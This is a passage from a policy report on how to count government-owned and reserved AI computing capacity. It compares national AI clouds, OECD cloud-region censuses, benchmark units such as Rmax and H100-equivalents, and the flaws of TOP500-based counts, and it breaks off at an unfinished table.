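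These chips do not belong to the Indian government. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the mission has "empanelled" them through 14 companies, with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. Empanelling a supplier means putting it on a list of approved sellers with agreed terms. Approved users apply through a government portal, and the subsidy lowers what they pay.

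The Japanese state owns 6,128 chips through its national AI cloud, ABCI. India's national AI cloud, IndiaAI, nominally has about six times as many, but the Indian state owns none of them. Elets eGov calls the Indian total "public AI compute capacity", which is fair if "public" means open to the public at a subsidised price, but the total would be misleading in a table of government assets.

### Capacity owned, reserved and used

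The three clouds are easier to compare if a count separates owned, reserved and used capacity. Owned capacity is the number of chips of which the state is the economic owner on a given date. Reserved capacity is the number of chips that the state, or the users it supports, has a right to use for a stated period, whoever owns them. Used capacity is the computing those users have done, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

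Reports of reserved capacity need to give the duration as well as the number of chips. The smallest booking under ABCI's discount scheme, 256 chips for 90 days, comes to 552,960 chip-hours, the same as reserving about 63 chips for a year. A government that reported only "256 chips reserved" would make the booking look about four times as large as it is on an annual basis.

| Cloud | Chips the state owns | Chips reserved for the state or its users | Use |
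|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI (Japan) | 6,128 | All 6,128, since a public institute decides who gets access | Chip-hours run by admitted users |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Probably none, if Oracle bears the risks | Somewhere between a small share and all of the 4,000-plus | Chip-hours run by government departments |
| IndiaAI | None | Up to 38,231, depending on whether the 14 companies must hold chips back for the mission | Subsidised chip-hours |

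How much computing capacity the IndiaAI Mission has reserved depends on its contracts with suppliers. If a supplier has to keep its empanelled chips free for IndiaAI users, the mission has reserved them. If the supplier can rent them to other customers whenever no approved user wants them, the mission has only agreed on a price for them.

A national AI cloud with more chips does not necessarily deliver more computing. If all of IndiaAI's 38,231 chips ran all year, they would provide about 335 million chip-hours, compared with about 54 million for ABCI. But if approved Indian users took up a tenth of their chips' time and ABCI was 80 percent busy, IndiaAI would deliver about 33 million chip-hours and ABCI about 43 million. These rates are hypothetical, and the true ones could easily favour India. The number of approved projects does not show how much the chips are used, because one project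 might need a single chip for a week and another a thousand chips for months.

The task force first asked how much computing capacity a country has. Owned capacity is the most stable measure of this because it does not change when a contract ends or a budget runs out. But a minister who wants to know what researchers could use next month needs the figure for reserved capacity, and anyone judging whether a subsidy worked needs the figure for compute hours. Publishing only owned capacity would also make a government that rents look as if it had done nothing.

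### The same chips in two counts

The company that hosts a national cloud and the government that pays for it can both report the same chips. Oracle can count its 4,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi as commercial capacity, and the emirate can count them as part of its sovereign cloud. Adding the two figures would credit the United Arab Emirates with 8,000 chips instead of 4,000. Adding the 14 companies' data centres to the mission's total would cause the same double counting in India.

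National AI clouds probably often run on hardware owned by commercial cloud companies. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins observed in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a study of where commercial clouds keep their AI chips, that many governments were working with the largest cloud companies on national AI computing projects, which in practice relied on privately owned infrastructure. A national total that adds "sovereign" capacity to commercial capacity will therefore count some chips twice, unless the compiler knows which chips are included in both.

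A state-owned cloud can be counted twice if it is also listed as a supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 is on the TOP500 list as a research supercomputer with a Linpack speed of 145.1 petaFLOP/s, and it is also a national AI cloud with a peak of 6.22 exaFLOP/s. Someone who took supercomputers from one source and clouds from another could easily include both entries, because the speeds differ by a factor of more than 40 and seem to belong to two machines. Much of the gap comes from precision, since the TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic and the peak figure is for lower precision. The TOP500 entry also dates from 2024, before ABCI 3.0 was fully running, so it may cover only part of the machine.

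As with LUMI, the simplest solution is to enter each chip once, under its economic owner, and to show any reservation beside it as an "of which" item. If a company owns 10,000 chips, a government reserves 4,000 of them and its researchers use 3,000, the total is 10,000, of which 4,000 are reserved and 3,000 in use. Adding the three figures together would give 17,000. The method works only if the compiler can match the government's reservation to the company's site, so both records need to identify the site in the same way. Cross-border reservations need the same treatment, or the host country and the customer's country could both report the chips.

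### The Aramco and Google case

Saudi Aramco's partnership with Google Cloud, which VentureBeat gives as a borderline case for the task force, raises the same question of ownership. The deal's terms determine how much state capacity it creates. If Google buys the chips and Aramco only helps to sell the service, the Saudi state owns no chips and has reserved none. If Aramco buys the hardware and Google supplies the software, the chips belong to a public corporation, as Eni's HPC6 would if Italy controls Eni. If Aramco commits to renting a fixed amount for several years, it has reserved capacity, some of it to resell. In all three cases, the Saudi firms that use the service pay for it, so counting their hours as government use would be wrong.

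The state's shareholding in Aramco is therefore not enough to make the service a national AI cloud. It would be reasonable to record the partnership, as Strier's overview suggested for commercial clouds in general, and to add chips to the state's total only after the parties disclose who bears the risks. The Abu Dhabi project deserves the same caution, although the case for including it is stronger because a government department sponsors it and its main purpose is public administration.

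### The census of cloud regions

While the ownership of these clouds remained unclear, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford found a way to observe part of the commercial market. Customers who rent chips from a large cloud company must choose a region, and the company's website shows which chips each region offers. The researchers used these listings to take a census in October 2023, which became the pilot for the OECD's method.

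The census covered six companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. For each region, it recorded the country and whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips. The H100, from 2023, was then the most powerful for training. The A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. The H800 and A800 were versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. A country with the H100 or A100 counted as having chips relevant to training, and a country with only the V100 counted as having chips better suited to inference, or "deployment".

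One study found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 101 of them offered at least one of the AI chips it checked for. Only nine had the H100, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 against 22), but most of China's relied on the V100. No company offered the H800 or A800 anywhere.

The OECD published the results for its members. Thirteen countries hosted chips fit for both training and deployment, four hosted chips for deployment only, and the rest had none. The OECD also reports 101 regions in its member countries, which matches the sum of the census's country table, and 52 of those regions had AI chips. The number of regions with AI chips worldwide is also 101, but both figures are correct. The table below uses the same data to split the countries without AI chips into groups.

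| What the six companies offered in October 2023 | OECD countries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fit for training and deployment | 13 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Chips for deployment only | 4 | Chile, Mexico, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Cloud regions, but none of the five chips | 5 | Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland, Spain |
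| No cloud region | 16 | All other members |

The method counts only commercial clouds, so it leaves out the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, which has 11,912 AI chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. Lehdonvirta and colleagues themselves suggested that LUMI might be a serious alternative to commercial clouds for developing AI, but their table puts Finland in the same broad group as countries with no AI chips at all.

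The census also left out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), although these probably make up a significant share of the world's AI compute. It recorded whether a region offered a chip, but not how many it had. The researchers interviewed ten specialists, three of them from large cloud companies, to find out, but none could or would give a figure because the companies treat the numbers as highly confidential. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would probably show an even larger American lead.

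The OECD working paper of October 2025, by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, turned this census into a repeatable method. It extended the coverage from six companies to nine by adding the European providers OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale, which OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists with the original six. The nine account for more than 70 percent of world spending on commercial clouds. The results the OECD reported still came from the six-company pilot.

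In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted 225 cloud regions run by nine companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had chips for training, and nine had chips for inference only. The United States had 26 regions with AI chips, and China had 22, five fewer than its 2023 count. The addition of European companies to the census cannot explain the fall in China. Chinese companies may have withdrawn old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips qualified.

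Hawkins and colleagues also asked who controls this computing power. They looked at where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that designed its chips. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had both data centres at home and domestic companies running them. None of the three measures covers state ownership, so an Amazon data centre in Virginia counts as American on all of them even though the American government does not own it.

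### Availability zones and chip tiers

The OECD has since automated the work. In the 2026 version, software collects a list of what each company offers from its application programming interface (API), which customers' programs use to order servers. The OECD uses only information that an ordinary customer could get, though some companies require an account to see it.

The unit has changed from the region to the availability zone, which is the smallest location that a customer can choose. A region contains one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres, so counts of zones cannot be compared with the earlier counts of regions, even for the same company.

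The list of companies has changed too. The seven now on it are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Compared with the 2025 list, Baidu is new and Huawei, OVH and Hetzner are missing. The OECD plans to add more, including Huawei, Oracle and the American AI cloud company CoreWeave.

The new version places every chip in one of four tiers. Tier 1 chips can handle training, fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model with further data) and inference. Tier 2 chips can handle fine-tuning and inference, Tier 3 only inference, and Tier 4 no AI work. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B300 are in Tier 1, along with Amazon's Trainium. The V100 and the GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming card, are in Tier 2. The T4 is in Tier 3 and the old P100 in Tier 4.

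Each zone takes the tier of the best chip it offers, and zones without any GPU form a fifth group. The OECD then calculates the share of each country's zones in each tier. A country with a single zone of 50,000 H100 chips and a country with four zones of 100 H100 chips each would both have 100 percent of their zones in Tier 1. The second country would have four times as many zones as the first but less than 1 percent as many chips.

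The classification differs from the one used for the 2023 results. The pilot counted only the H100 and A100 as training chips among those on offer, whereas Tier 1 includes processors from Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Tencent, and the Nvidia A40, which was designed largely for graphics. A country could therefore move from "deployment only" to Tier 1 without gaining any new chips. The OECD advises caution when comparing versions of the data, though mainly because companies' offerings change quickly.

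The published list also seems to contain a mistake. Google's TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, which cannot be right because the tiers differ on whether a chip can handle training. Google's TPU v4 is missing, although versions 5, 6 and 7 are listed. Most likely, the Tier 1 entry should read v4, which would leave the v3 in Tier 2 beside the V100, a chip of about the same age. If so, the error would affect only zones where the v3 was the best chip, and only if the software used the wrong entry.

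### What a state cloud would have to publish

None of the three national clouds would be identifiable in the 2026 data. ABCI is not a commercial provider. The Abu Dhabi chips are on Oracle's cloud, which the OECD has not yet added. Adding Oracle would bring in its ordinary Abu Dhabi region but might still miss a Dedicated Region, since a company has no reason to advertise capacity that only one customer can use. The 14 companies behind IndiaAI could appear only if they were among the seven, and even then an API would not show which chips the mission subsidises.

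The current method could include a state cloud with little extra work if its operator published and maintained a machine-readable list of each site's location and the chip models available to users there. ABCI already publishes most of this on its website. It has H200 chips at one site, so it would count as one Tier 1 zone in Japan if the OECD agreed to include a service that is not open to every paying customer.

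That would put ABCI on the map but not show its size, because ABCI, with 6,128 chips, would count the same as a commercial zone with a few dozen. A state cloud would also need to publish how many chips of each model it has. Cloud companies keep these numbers from their competitors, but a public research institute has less reason to, and AIST publishes its own. Some governments may still refuse for security reasons.

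To show that the capacity belongs to the state, the operator would have to disclose the economic owner. If a company owns the chips, the operator would also have to disclose how many the government has reserved, until when, and whether the company offers the same chips through its commercial service. For Abu Dhabi, this would mean disclosing whether the 4,000 chips are in the dedicated or the ordinary region and how many the department has booked. IndiaAI would need to break down its 38,231 chips by company, site and model, and publish the chip-hours its users receive.

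## Turning unlike machines into one measure

Even if a government published the model, number and owner of every chip it has, readers might still be unable to tell which of two machines was bigger. Japan's public research institutes own Fugaku, which has no AI chips, and ABCI 3.0. Fugaku is three times as fast as ABCI on the 64-bit Linpack test, but at 8 bits ABCI is nearly three times as fast as Fugaku, with a theoretical speed of about 12 exaFLOP/s against 4.3.

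Summit, a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy ran at Oak Ridge from 2018 to 2024, is a good test case because figures for it exist in most of the possible units. It had 4,608 nodes with six Nvidia V100 chips each, or 27,648 chips, according to *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks* by Lu, Matheson and colleagues.

| Unit | Summit's size |
|---|---|
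| Rmax (64 bits, tested) | 0.149 exaFLOP/s |
| Rpeak (64 bits, theoretical) | 0.200 exaFLOP/s |
| Theoretical speed at 16 bits | 3.46 exaFLOP/s |
| Mixed-precision Linpack (HPL-MxP) | 0.445 exaFLOP/s at first, 1.411 later |
| Equivalents of one Nvidia H100 | About 3,500 or 1,750, depending on the rule |
| Electrical power | 13 megawatts |
| Hardware cost | About $200 million in 2025 dollars |

### Speed at 64 bits

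To get an Rmax, a computing centre times its machine solving n equations in n unknowns, then divides a fixed number of operations, (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n², by the time taken. Rpeak is the number of processors multiplied by each one's theoretical maximum speed, so it requires no run.

The gap between a machine's theoretical peak speed (Rpeak) and its measured speed (Rmax) varies a lot. By the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), Aurora, a US government machine in Illinois, reaches 51 percent of its peak, and JUPITER reaches 82 percent. Aurora is therefore 61 percent ahead of JUPITER on Rpeak but almost level with it on Rmax, at 1.012 exaFLOP/s to JUPITER's 1.000.

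Rmax is therefore the better of the two, and it has the longest history, going back to the first TOP500 list in 1993. But Linpack demands little of memory and networking, because the processors spend most of their time on data they already hold. Many scientific programs spend much longer waiting for data to arrive. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test that behaves more like those programs. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9 percent faster on HPCG.

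### Theoretical speed at 16 or 8 bits

For AI, the usual alternative is the manufacturer's figure for one chip at low precision, multiplied by the number of chips. A V100 can do 125 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) at 16 bits and 7.8 at 64 bits. Summit's 27,648 V100s come to about 3.5 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, some 23 times its Rmax. Most of that gap comes from precision, as the 16-bit peak is about 17 times the 64-bit peak. The rest comes from comparing a theoretical speed with a tested one. A slide from Russian Supercomputing Days (2019) gives a similar figure of 3.3 exaFLOP/s.

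In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues give Summit's 16-bit speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which must be a misprint for 3.5 × 10^18. Their main text has xAI's Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20, achieving over 50 times Summit's performance. The lower speed gives a ratio of 57 and agrees with the count of chips, while the footnote's speed gives a ratio of less than 6. Using the footnote's figure in a national total would overstate US capacity by nine times Summit's actual speed.

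Anyone who knows a machine's chips can calculate its theoretical speed, even if the owner has never run a test. But the figure doesn't reflect the rest of the machine. Two clusters with the same chips get the same figure even if one has a slow network that leaves chips idle during large training runs. Pilz and colleagues include clusters with slow networks in their data because, they argue, an owner can replace the network for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. Theoretical speed also leaves out differences in software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X chip was less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training, despite a higher theoretical speed.

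The figure should also state its precision and whether it is a "sparse" speed. Some manufacturers advertise this higher speed, which applies only when many of the numbers are zero, and Pilz and colleagues leave it out. Chinese announcements sometimes give a speed without its precision. For a machine like Summit, the speed could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.5 exaFLOP/s, depending on the precision.

### The mixed-precision Linpack test

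HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, is meant to measure low-precision speed on a whole machine. As Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) describe in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, the machine first splits the matrix of equations into two triangular ones that are easy to solve. This step runs at low precision, usually 16 bits, takes most of the time and gives a rough answer. The machine then improves the answer at 64 bits until the error passes the same check that ordinary Linpack uses.

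The score is the number of operations ordinary Linpack would need, divided by the time taken. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that the result is not in traditional FLOP/s, because the operations differ from one stage to the next. It is closer to the speed a 64-bit machine would need to finish in the same time.

Scores depend heavily on programming, so a country with good programmers will appear to have more hardware. Buck's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record* reported a first result of 445 petaFLOP/s for Summit, against 148 on ordinary Linpack. Summit had reached 1.15 exaFLOP/s by June 2021, and Lu and colleagues later got 1.411, more than three times the first score on the same model of chip. Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, went from 6.86 exaFLOP/s in May 2022 to 9.95 a year later, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs it, and now stands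 at 11.4.

The technical note *HPL MxP* criticises the benchmark because a team can roughly double its score by halving the precision, while solving the same problem to the same accuracy. This is possible because almost all the running time goes into the low-precision stage. Some teams began submitting 8-bit runs around November 2025, and the organisers then set a minimum of 16 bits. ABCI 3.0 has two scores in the June 2026 results, 2.368 and 1.216 exaFLOP/s. They probably come from an 8-bit and a 16-bit run, though TOP500 doesn't explain them.

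TOP500 also publishes each machine's "speedup", its mixed-precision score divided by its 64-bit Linpack score. The highest, 24.4, belongs to a SoftBank cluster with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A high speedup can come partly from a poor 64-bit score, and Dongarra and Luszczek note that 64-bit performance fell from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to Blackwell.

Even so, the test is a useful correction to Rmax. LineShine, which has no AI chips, is 2.2 times as fast as JUPITER on Linpack, but the two are practically identical in mixed precision, at 7.9227 and 7.9221 exaFLOP/s.

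### Training times

MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to what AI developers do. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set standard. Memory, networking and software all affect the result. Strier's 2021 note on the OECD's task force discussed encouraging new kinds of MLPerf submission to produce data for policy makers, and David Kanter, the head of MLCommons' benchmarks, later supported the expert group.

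MLPerf's training results are times, which can't simply be added across machines. Two machines that each train a model in 20 minutes would not necessarily train it in 10 minutes together, and may not be able to work together at all. Submitters can also enter only part of a machine, and MLCommons replaces the models as the field changes, so results from different years may not be comparable. A government could use MLPerf to check that a new cluster performs as well as its chips should, but it is much less suitable as the unit for an inventory. Pilz and colleagues also found that owners had not widely adopted it.

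### Equivalents of one reference chip

Many compilers now convert everything into numbers of one well-known chip, usually the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) used this unit for the computing capacity of the whole world. The formula is:

**H100-equivalents = (n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …) ÷ s(H100)**

Here n is the number of chips of each type and s is the speed of one chip at a stated precision. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. A university with 1,000 V100s, at 125 teraFLOP/s each, and 500 H100s therefore has (1,000 × 125 + 500 × 989) ÷ 989, or about 626 H100-equivalents, compared with about 3,500 for Summit.

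Epoch AI's published totals follow a slightly different rule. Pilz and colleagues take each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, and always divide by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is about 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Because the V100's fast matrix units work at 16 bits but not at 8, a V100 counts for half as much as before, and Summit had only about 1,750 H100-equivalents.

The rule is defensible because developers have been moving to 8-bit training, which puts chips that can't do it at a disadvantage. But it affects comparisons between countries. In March 2025 the American machines in the dataset had 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents the figures were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. The second ratio is probably higher because a larger share of Chinese capacity consisted of chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic.

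The conversion also ignores memory. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so ABCI's 6,128 H200s count as 6,128 H100s, although an H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory and an H100 has 80. The extra memory helps most with inference on large models. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but performs comparably on some inference tasks, according to Pilz and colleagues. Measuring in H100-equivalents would therefore greatly understate the capacity of a country that bought H20s to run chatbots.

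Before using the formula, whoever compiles the data has to decide what counts as one chip. AMD's MI250X contains two separate dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Frontier has four of these chips in each of its 9,408 nodes, which makes 37,632 chips or 75,264 dies. If a government reports the number of dies and the compiler multiplies it by the speed of a whole chip, the result is twice what it should be.

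### Power and cost

Electricity is an attractive unit because even an operator that keeps its chips secret may have to apply for the grid connection a large data centre needs. TOP500 publishes the power that many machines draw during the Linpack test. Where the owner gives no figure, Pilz and colleagues multiply the chip's rated power by the number of chips, by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers and the network, and by a factor for cooling and electrical losses (1.10 for 2025).

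The multiplier of 2.03 comes from one H100 server and doesn't suit every machine. For Summit, the formula gives about 21 megawatts, using the V100's rated power of 300 watts and the 2018 cooling factor of 1.26, but Pilz and colleagues list 13 megawatts. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses 1.82 instead of 2.03, which lowers the estimate to 19 megawatts. TOP500 power figures need adjusting upward because they are averages during the test, and Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times higher.

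Even an accurate figure in megawatts shows only how much electricity a machine can use. Aurora draws 38.7 megawatts on the Linpack test and JUPITER 15.8, for nearly the same Rmax. Among the leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year between 2019 and 2025, so a megawatt provided almost six times as much computing at the end of that period as at the start. A national total in megawatts would therefore overstate the relative computing capacity of a government that kept its old machines running.

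Purchase cost depends on who is buying. To estimate a missing price, Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, 1.23 for the network between them, and 0.85 for a typical discount, or about 1.71 overall. The 2019 conference slide on Summit gives a "street value" of $15,000 per chip. At that price, the chips would cost $415 million and the whole machine $711 million, but Pilz and colleagues put the actual cost at about $200 million in 2025 dollars.

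National laboratories negotiate discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite a press report implying that Oak Ridge got its chips at close to half price, and that companies had historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the laboratories. Contract prices may also include several years of running costs. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth in 90 percent of cases, which is too wide a margin for ranking countries of similar size. Cost is still worth recording as a measure of government spending.

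### Hours delivered to users

All the units so far describe what a machine could do. Hours delivered measure the capacity that was used, so only they reflect time lost to breakdowns, maintenance and empty queues. They have to come from the operator's records.

Chip-hours also need converting, because some chips do more work in an hour than others. Running all year, Summit could have supplied 242 million chip-hours, and ABCI 3.0 can supply 54 million. At 16-bit precision, Summit's total equals about 31 million H100-hours, while ABCI 3.0's is still 54 million. ABCI 3.0 can therefore do about 1.8 times as much AI work with less than a quarter of the chip-hours.

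Hours also don't measure how much of the chips' speed was used. When Pilz and colleagues calculate the size of machine needed for a training run, they assume the chips average 40 percent of their theoretical speed. A poorly written program on 100 reserved chips may get far less, but the operator will log the same number of hours.

The most practical basis for an inventory is probably a list of chips by model, from which anyone can calculate speed at any precision. Rmax and HPL-MxP scores can go beside it as evidence that the machine works, and hours as evidence that people use it. LineShine and Fugaku have no AI chips, so the inventory would need to list their processors instead.

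### Performance classes

An alternative to a single number is to group machines by what they can do. Strier's note suggested "leadership-class" and "center-class" AI systems, and the OECD repeated the idea in its 2023 blueprint, calling the results less specific but more user-friendly. Leadership-class is an American term for the few machines, such as Summit and Frontier, that can handle the largest problems. Centre-class presumably means machines that a university or regional computing centre would run. Neither document defines the boundary between the two classes.

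Grouping supercomputers into classes shows whether a country has built larger machines or more of them, which a total does not. The OECD warned that ten supercomputers with the same combined Rmax as one large machine are not equivalent to it, because a job cannot run across all ten.

EuroHPC classes supercomputers as mid-range, pre-exascale or exascale. Exascale means at least one exaFLOP/s, and pre-exascale starts at about a tenth of that. LUMI is pre-exascale and JUPITER is exascale.

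Fixed bands like these are easy to understand, but a machine's band depends on the arithmetic precision used to measure it. OLCF's *Benchmarking Mixed Precision Performance* (2021) explained that Summit was not an exascale machine even though it had passed one exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, because the label refers to 64-bit arithmetic. If 16-bit arithmetic counted, ABCI 3.0 would be at six times the exascale threshold. Fixed bands also become outdated as machines get faster. No computer could reach one exaFLOP/s at 64 bits in 2018, but five machines on the TOP500 now do.

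A moving threshold avoids this by comparing each machine with the best of its day. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it first became operational. They measured performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits, whichever gave the highest speed. That suits a study of which machines could train advanced models, because the performance of the leading systems was growing 2.5-fold a year, so a cluster that was impressive in 2019 would have been unremarkable in 2024.

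It works badly for counting what governments own. Nano4, at Taiwan's national computing centre, has 1,760 H200 chips and entered formal operation on 1 July 2026, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. By Epoch AI's conversion, Nano4 is therefore almost exactly the size of Summit. Summit qualified easily, as the leading system in 2019. But the two largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks had 2,120,369 H100-equivalents between them in November 2026, by ITPro's account, so the larger has at least 1.06 million. One percent of that is over 10,000. Under the original rule Nano4 would miss the threshold by a factor of six, and ABCI 3.0 would also miss it if it opened today. (A site may contain more than one cluster, but the leader would have to be much smaller than the site for Nano4 to qualify.)

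Taiwan would have a new national machine as powerful as the world's leading machine seven years earlier, but the dataset would not include it. The effect also grows over time. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, a country that started with a machine at 4 percent of the leader's size and kept replacing it would drop below 1 percent after about four years and disappear from the data, even though its government's computing power had grown thirteenfold.

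Epoch AI no longer moves the threshold. It requires systems after 2024 to have the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which was 1 percent of the leading cluster at the end of that year, and systems before 2017 to have 10^16 FLOP/s. Nano4 and ABCI 3.0 meet the threshold. ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore's national research machine, has 320 H100s and falls below it, although it is a significant public asset for a country of six million people.

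The TOP500's entry threshold also moves, because the list always has 500 places. Tom's Hardware reported that the slowest machine on it had 2.662 petaFLOP/s in June 2026 and 2.857 in November. A government-owned machine with 2.7 petaFLOP/s would have dropped off the list between those editions even if its performance had not changed.

For an inventory, it seems best to include every machine above a low fixed performance floor and to list its share of the current leader's performance in a separate column, as a measure of how competitive it is. Compilers could then define leadership-class as, say, 1 percent of the leader's performance or more, and move a machine down a class as it aged without deleting it.

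### Scientific and AI work on the same machine

Government supercomputers rarely do only AI. The Department of Energy designed Summit for many kinds of science, and its V100 chips could simulate stars as well as train neural networks. Counting all of its 3.5 exaFLOP/s as AI compute measures how much AI work it could have done if it had run nothing else.

It is better to report a machine's whole capacity once and give the AI share of its hours beside it than to scale the capacity by that share. Scaling understates what the state could do. If AI projects took 30 percent of Summit's hours, the scaled figure would be about 1 exaFLOP/s, but a minister who wanted to train a large model in an emergency could have had all 27,648 chips. Adding Summit's 0.2 exaFLOP/s for science to its 3.5 for AI would also be a mistake, since both figures describe the same chips, and an hour spent at 64 bits is not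 available at 16.

There is little data on the share of computing used for AI. The OECD's blueprint cites a Google study in which machine learning accounted for less than 15 percent of the company's energy use between 2019 and 2021. It also cites an unnamed cloud provider whose business customers spent 7 to 10 percent of their computing budgets on AI, with about 40 percent of that AI spending going to ordinary processors. Both figures predate the boom in chatbots, and neither covers government machines.

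Operators could identify AI use better from records they probably already have, because researchers usually have to apply for time and describe their project. Deciding which projects are AI would still take judgement. A weather service that trains a neural network to predict storms is doing both science and AI. Neither the chip nor the numerical precision is a reliable guide, since physicists can run conventional simulations on H100s, and some simulations now use 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic for part of the work. The simplest rule is to count a job as AI if it trains or runs a neural network, and to let operators report mixed projects separately.

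### Which date to use

The government announces a supercomputer, the supplier installs it, users start work on it, and eventually the owner switches it off. A list could include the machine at any of these stages. They can be years apart, and governments publicise the early ones.

Announced capacity can be much larger than real capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 8,192 H100s in operation at an Indian cluster belonging to Nidar Infrastructure, a private company. The company had another 10,240 newer chips on order, but in January 2026 it withdrew the registration that mentioned them, and Air Street Press could not confirm that either batch was ever installed. Counting orders would have more than doubled the cluster's chip count. The index sorts chips into deployed, installing and announced. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* similarly marks each system as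 operational, not yet operational or decommissioned. Pilz and colleagues set aside 113 of the 825 entries they had collected because the machines were still only planned.

The date of first operation is hard to establish. Pilz and colleagues mostly use the date of the first report that a system exists, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. The delay can be longer if the owner doesn't disclose the machine. LineShine was "previously unlisted" (TOP500, 2026) until it appeared at number one in June 2026, although a machine of that size takes more than a month to build.

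Large machines also start running in stages. JUPITER entered the TOP500 in June 2025 at a preliminary 793 petaFLOP/s, while engineers were still bringing it online (Shilov, *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*). It had reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s by TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list. A count in summer 2025 would have put it in a lower EuroHPC band than one that winter.

Epoch AI creates a new record for a cluster when an upgrade raises its performance by more than 20 percent or replaces most of its chips, and links the new record to the old one. JUPITER's Linpack score rose by 26 percent between the two lists as engineers finished the original machine. A compiler who applied the 20 percent test to scores instead of chips would wrongly record an upgrade, and would count JUPITER twice in Germany's total if the older record stayed in it.

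Retirement gets the least attention. Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024, so a dataset that still counted it would overstate the American government's capacity by 3.5 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. Countries could avoid most of these problems by all reporting on the same day, such as 31 December, and counting only machines that outside users or the owner's own staff could use that day. They would list machines under construction in a separate column with expected opening dates, and confirm every year that older machines were still running.

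## What lists based on voluntary entries show

The TOP500 is the closest thing to a regular international count of large machines. It has used the same unit, Rmax, from the start, and it comes out on fixed dates. But its compilers rely on results that owners choose to send in, so a country's total depends on which results its computing centres submit as well as on which machines they have.

### How a machine gets onto the list

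TOP500 began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. Its creators repeated it that November out of curiosity, and the list has come out twice a year since then. A supercomputer's owner, or often its manufacturer, runs the Linpack benchmark and submits the result through a web page.

The test run itself is short. Its length can be calculated from the size of the problem and the machine's Rmax. LineShine solved 37.6 million equations in about four and a half hours, El Capitan solved 24.8 million in about an hour and a half, and Eagle, a Microsoft cloud machine, solved 11.8 million in 33 minutes. But engineers usually need many practice runs first, and researchers can't use the machine during that time.

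Some owners choose not to enter their supercomputers in the Top500 list. The University of Illinois never entered Blue Waters, a supercomputer funded by the US National Science Foundation, because its managers thought the Linpack benchmark was a poor guide to scientific usefulness. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the ranked machines as those that "happened to submit benchmark results".

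In June 2026, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) recorded each machine's site, town, country, manufacturer, year, number of cores, Rmax, Rpeak and segment label, such as "Research" or "Industry", and in many cases its power draw. The data have no field for the owner, the funder or the number of AI chips.

### Whether the segment label can stand in for ownership

Filtering the list for the segment label "Government" would not find any state-owned machines among the top 19 in June 2026. Eleven of those machines were labelled "Research", four "Industry", two "Academic" and two "Others".

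The table groups the same 19 machines by owner, as far as public information shows, and gives each group's share of the 18,730 petaFLOP/s that all 500 systems reached together.

| Owner | Machines | Segment label | Rmax (petaFLOP/s) | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
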